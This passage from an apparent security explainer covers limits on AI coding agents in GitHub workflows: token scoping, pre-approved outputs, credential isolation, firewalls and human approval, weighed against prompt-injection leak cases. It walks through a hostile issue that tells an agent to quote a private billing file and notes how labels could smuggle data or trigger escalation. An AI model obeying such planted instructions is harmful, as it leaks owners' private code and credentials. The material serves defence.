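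GitHub Agentic Workflows also gives the agent read-only access by default, but lets it propose changes. GitHub calls these pre-approved outputs "safe outputs". GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how they work:

1. The workflow's author lists the kinds of change the agent may propose and how many of each, for example at most three pull requests.
2. The agent submits its proposals to a program that stores them without publishing anything.
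3. After the agent has finished, conventional software checks the kind and number of proposals and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.
4. A separate job with permission to write publishes what remains.

By default, the changes go to the repository where the workflow runs. The workflow's author can name another destination or enter a wildcard, which lets the agent choose the repository. With a wildcard, the write job's token is the main limit on where the agent can publish.

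The same design keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the runner. Outside the container, one program holds the GitHub token and another holds the model key, and they forward the agent's requests. This should make thefts like those in Comment and Control much harder, because a search of the container should not find either credential. It does not prevent a leak like GitLost, where the agent could use the token without seeing it and the author had permitted public comments.

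GitHub says workflow authors can also bypass the list of safe outputs by granting the agent's job direct write permission or by adding a custom job.

GitHub has also added protections aimed at leaks between repositories, which its workflows did not previously prevent. On 12 July 2026, six days after Noma disclosed GitLost, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), a code change that lets workflow authors opt out of default protections against private data reaching public places. Judging by the names in the code, these protections restrict the agent to public repositories and check who can see a destination before the agent writes there. In strict mode, the default, authors can exempt particular MCP servers from the destination check but can't turn off the protections altogether.

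In September, GitHub (2026) announced that the software would also generate data-flow rules automatically for workflows that use an app. Noma's test came before both changes, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped the leak.

For agents on developers' computers, an organization can limit the creation of public repositories. GitHub recommends that owners let members create only private or internal repositories and prevent them from changing a repository's visibility. An owner has to apply both settings, and neither covers members' personal accounts, where Glow found most of the PixelLeak images.

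Network restrictions limit which servers the agent can contact. Agentic Workflows includes a firewall that is on by default and blocks every address the workflow's author hasn't allowed. One of GitHub's own workflows, which looks for new versions of developer tools, tried to contact a ChatGPT address in every recent run, and the firewall blocked it without affecting the task. But in a test run on the July code change, the firewall blocked the server that supplies packages for the Go programming language, which is probably why the build failed. The author then has to decide whether to allow the address.

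| Limit on writing | Who sets it | On by default? | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode in the MCP server | The developer | No | Commenting and opening pull requests |
| Pre-approved outputs | The workflow's author | Yes | Any change the author didn't foresee |
| Protections against private data reaching public places | GitHub, with exemptions by the workflow's author | Apparently, since July 2026 | Publishing documentation for private code |
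| Private or internal new repositories only | The organization's owner | No | Starting an open-source project without an owner's help |
| Firewall in Agentic Workflows | The workflow's author | Yes | Downloading from a site that isn't on the list |

### When a person has to approve

By default, Claude Desktop and Copilot CLI ask the developer for approval before an agent takes certain actions. The developer can turn these requests off, and must do so for the agent to work unattended.

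On GitHub, a maintainer can also require approval before an outside contributor's pull request starts a workflow, but approval doesn't make the agent any safer once the workflow runs.

Agentic Workflows can require approval after the agent has finished but before anything becomes public. The workflow's author adds a job that waits for a reviewer, and the repository's settings list who may approve. GitHub's own infrastructure enforces the wait, so the agent can't bypass it. In the GitLost case, a reviewer would have seen the comment quoting a private README before the public could. The approval step is off by default, and turning it on delays replies until a reviewer is available.

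An automatic check for threats can run before the reviewer sees the output, but it should not replace the reviewer, because it can fail without blocking anything. In GitHub's own repository in July, the check produced no result for one agent's output. The workflow ran the check in a warn-only mode, so it opened the agent's pull request anyway, with a notice that manual review was required.

Approval is a weaker safeguard when people give it out of habit. Anthropic reports that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests. This does not by itself prove carelessness, since careful users would also approve most requests if most are harmless. But a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to examine the next one closely. Each request also shows only one step. Reading a billing file and opening a pull request may each be reasonable, so the developer has to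 remember approving the first to see the danger in the second.

Narrower permissions also reduce the number of access decisions a developer has to make. If the agent's token doesn't grant access to a billing repository, the developer never has to decide whether the agent should read it.

### One hostile issue in two configurations

Suppose Ana's weather library now belongs to an organization that also owns her private billing and scheduling repositories. She uses Agentic Workflows to sort the library's new issues into bugs, feature requests and questions. Most of the issues come from strangers, so she sets the integrity filter to "none".

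In the broad configuration, Ana stores a personal token with access to all the organization's repositories so the agent can recognize bugs her clients have already reported privately. She sets no list of allowed repositories, permits public comments, and turns off strict mode and the protections against private data reaching public places.

In the narrow configuration, she adds no token, so the agent has only the workflow token. She sets the list of allowed repositories to "current" and permits the agent to output only labels from a fixed set of six. The firewall and the other default protections stay on.

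A stranger then opens an issue about an incorrect temperature. In the issue, the stranger also asks the agent to compare the error with a file in the billing repository and to quote that file in its reply.

| What happens | Broad configuration | Narrow configuration |
|---|---|---|
| The issue starts the agent | The agent receives the full text | The agent receives the full text |
| The agent tries to read the billing file | The token and the list allow it | GitHub refuses, because the workflow token covers only the library |
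| The agent tries to quote the file in a comment | The write job finds no secret or forbidden address and publishes it | The agent has no file to quote, and the write job accepts no comments |
| Result | Anyone can read the billing file | The issue gets a label, which may be wrong |

The model behaves equally badly in both configurations, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the settings. The token matters most, because the agent with narrow access has no private file to leak by any route.

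Restricting the agent's writes to labels would greatly reduce a leak even if Ana had kept the broad token. Six labels allow at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the labels on one issue can carry six bits of information. A 1,000-byte file contains 8,000 bits, so an attacker would need at least 1,334 issues to extract it, assuming the agent encoded it perfectly and the file could not be compressed.

Labels can still do harm if other software acts on them. An approval label can get an outsider's issue past the integrity filter, and GitHub's description of the rule mentions no check on who added the label. If Ana's sorting agent could add that label, a hostile issue might cause it to do so, and the issue could then reach a more powerful agent that fixes bugs. Her fixed set of labels should therefore leave out any label that grants permission.

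With the narrow configuration, Ana loses automatic replies and the comparison with her clients' reports. She can restore the comparison by running another workflow inside the billing repository. GitHub lets a workflow read its own repository and all public ones by default, so the agent in that workflow needs no extra token to read the library's issues. It writes its findings only in the billing repository, where outsiders can't see them.

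However, the integrity filter is off by default in a private repository, so the new agent would read strangers' text unless Ana set a filter level. Planted instructions might still lead the agent to spoil its report or propose bad code.

### Which measures would have stopped the main cases

In the table below, "stops" means the measure would have blocked the route the data took, or was meant to take, and "reduces" means it would only have limited the damage. All entries are inferences from how each case worked, except the two marked as tested.

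| Measure | GitHub MCP | GitLost | Comment and Control | PixelLeak | GitCopies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limited to the repositories and actions the task needs | Stops | Stops | Reduces | Stops | Irrelevant |
| Filter on outsiders' text | Stops, if it covers lists of issues | Stops | Stops | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Pre-approved outputs | Stops, unless they include pull requests | Did not stop it, with comments allowed (tested) | Reduces | Stops | Irrelevant |
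| Credentials kept outside the agent's environment | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Stops, if the separation is complete | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| No new public repositories | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Stops, if it covers personal accounts | Irrelevant |
| Network restrictions | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Did not stop it on Copilot (tested) | Reduces | Stops |
| Approval by a person | Stops, if the person notices | Stops, if the person notices | Stops, if the person notices | Stops, if the person notices | Stops, if the person notices |

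A narrowly scoped token would have prevented both the GitHub MCP and GitLost leaks, in which planted text led an agent to copy material from one repository to another. In Comment and Control, the attackers wanted the credentials themselves. A narrowly scoped token would have left them less to steal, but they could still have taken the model's API key.

The filter would have stopped GitLost only if the issue really had come from an outsider. Projects are also more likely to turn off the filter than the other measures, because they want their agents to answer outsiders. A project that turns it off depends on the limits on the agent's token and outputs.

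Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment works only if the separation has no gaps. GitHub filtered Copilot's environment, but the Comment and Control researchers still found tokens there. Separate containers should be harder to get around than a filter, but neither GitHub's explanation of the design nor the attack on Copilot tests them.

PixelLeak and GitCopies concern agents on developers' own computers, where the protections in Agentic Workflows don't apply, so the entries for them assume that the company has an equivalent limit. In PixelLeak, network restrictions could block uploads to file-hosting sites, but not to GitHub. GitCopies needs no GitHub permission, so only network restrictions or an attentive person would stop the agent from sending the code.

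### Work that needs several repositories

A developer might object that limiting each agent to one repository would rule out much useful work. A change to a product may require changes to its documentation, its examples and the libraries it shares with other products, and companies often keep these in separate repositories.

The Aspire team at Microsoft, ten people who make tools for building distributed applications, had this problem. Their code is in one repository and their documentation website in another, and the documentation used to lag weeks behind. GitHub describes how the team now drafts documentation with Agentic Workflows:

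1. When a maintainer merges a change to the product, a workflow starts and an ordinary script works out which version of the documentation it belongs to.
2. The agent reads the change and decides whether users need to know about it. If so, it writes the documentation.
3. A separate job opens a draft pull request in the documentation repository.
4. The job asks someone who reviewed the original change to review the draft.

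The app's token covers only those two repositories. The write job can open pull requests only in the documentation repository, and only against its main branch or a release branch. It rejects changes to dependency lists, security settings and AGENTS.md, where the agent could otherwise plant standing instructions for other agents.

Between 3 May and 2 June 2026, the workflow ran 396 times and opened 82 pull requests. Maintainers merged all of them, half within 44.8 hours of the product change. The team had closed 9 of the 69 pull requests from an early, less accurate version, mostly because the agent had documented internal changes that users would never see. The team fixed this by giving the agent a stricter definition and examples of what to leave out.

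These figures come from GitHub's account of its own product, which does not compare them with measurements of the team's earlier practice. They do show that an agent can work across repositories without a token for the whole organization. A token is suitably limited if it covers the repositories the task needs and no others, even if the task needs several.

A reader could also easily copy the wrong part of the published settings. The list of allowed repositories is "microsoft/*", which covers every repository in the GitHub organization of that name. Only the app's token limits the agent to two repositories, so a team that copied the list but used a broader token would lose most of the protection. A comment in the file also describes the integrity setting as a check on workflow components, but according to GitHub's reference page, it filters text by author and merge status.

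Aspire is an easier case because both of its repositories are public. A company with private code and public documentation would need an agent that reads one and writes to the other, so even the narrowest workable token would allow a leak. Opening the pull request as a draft would not help, since anyone can read drafts on a public repository. GitHub's newer protections would probably block this work until the author made an exception. The company could instead have the agent write its drafts in a private repository and have a person check them before copying them to the public one.
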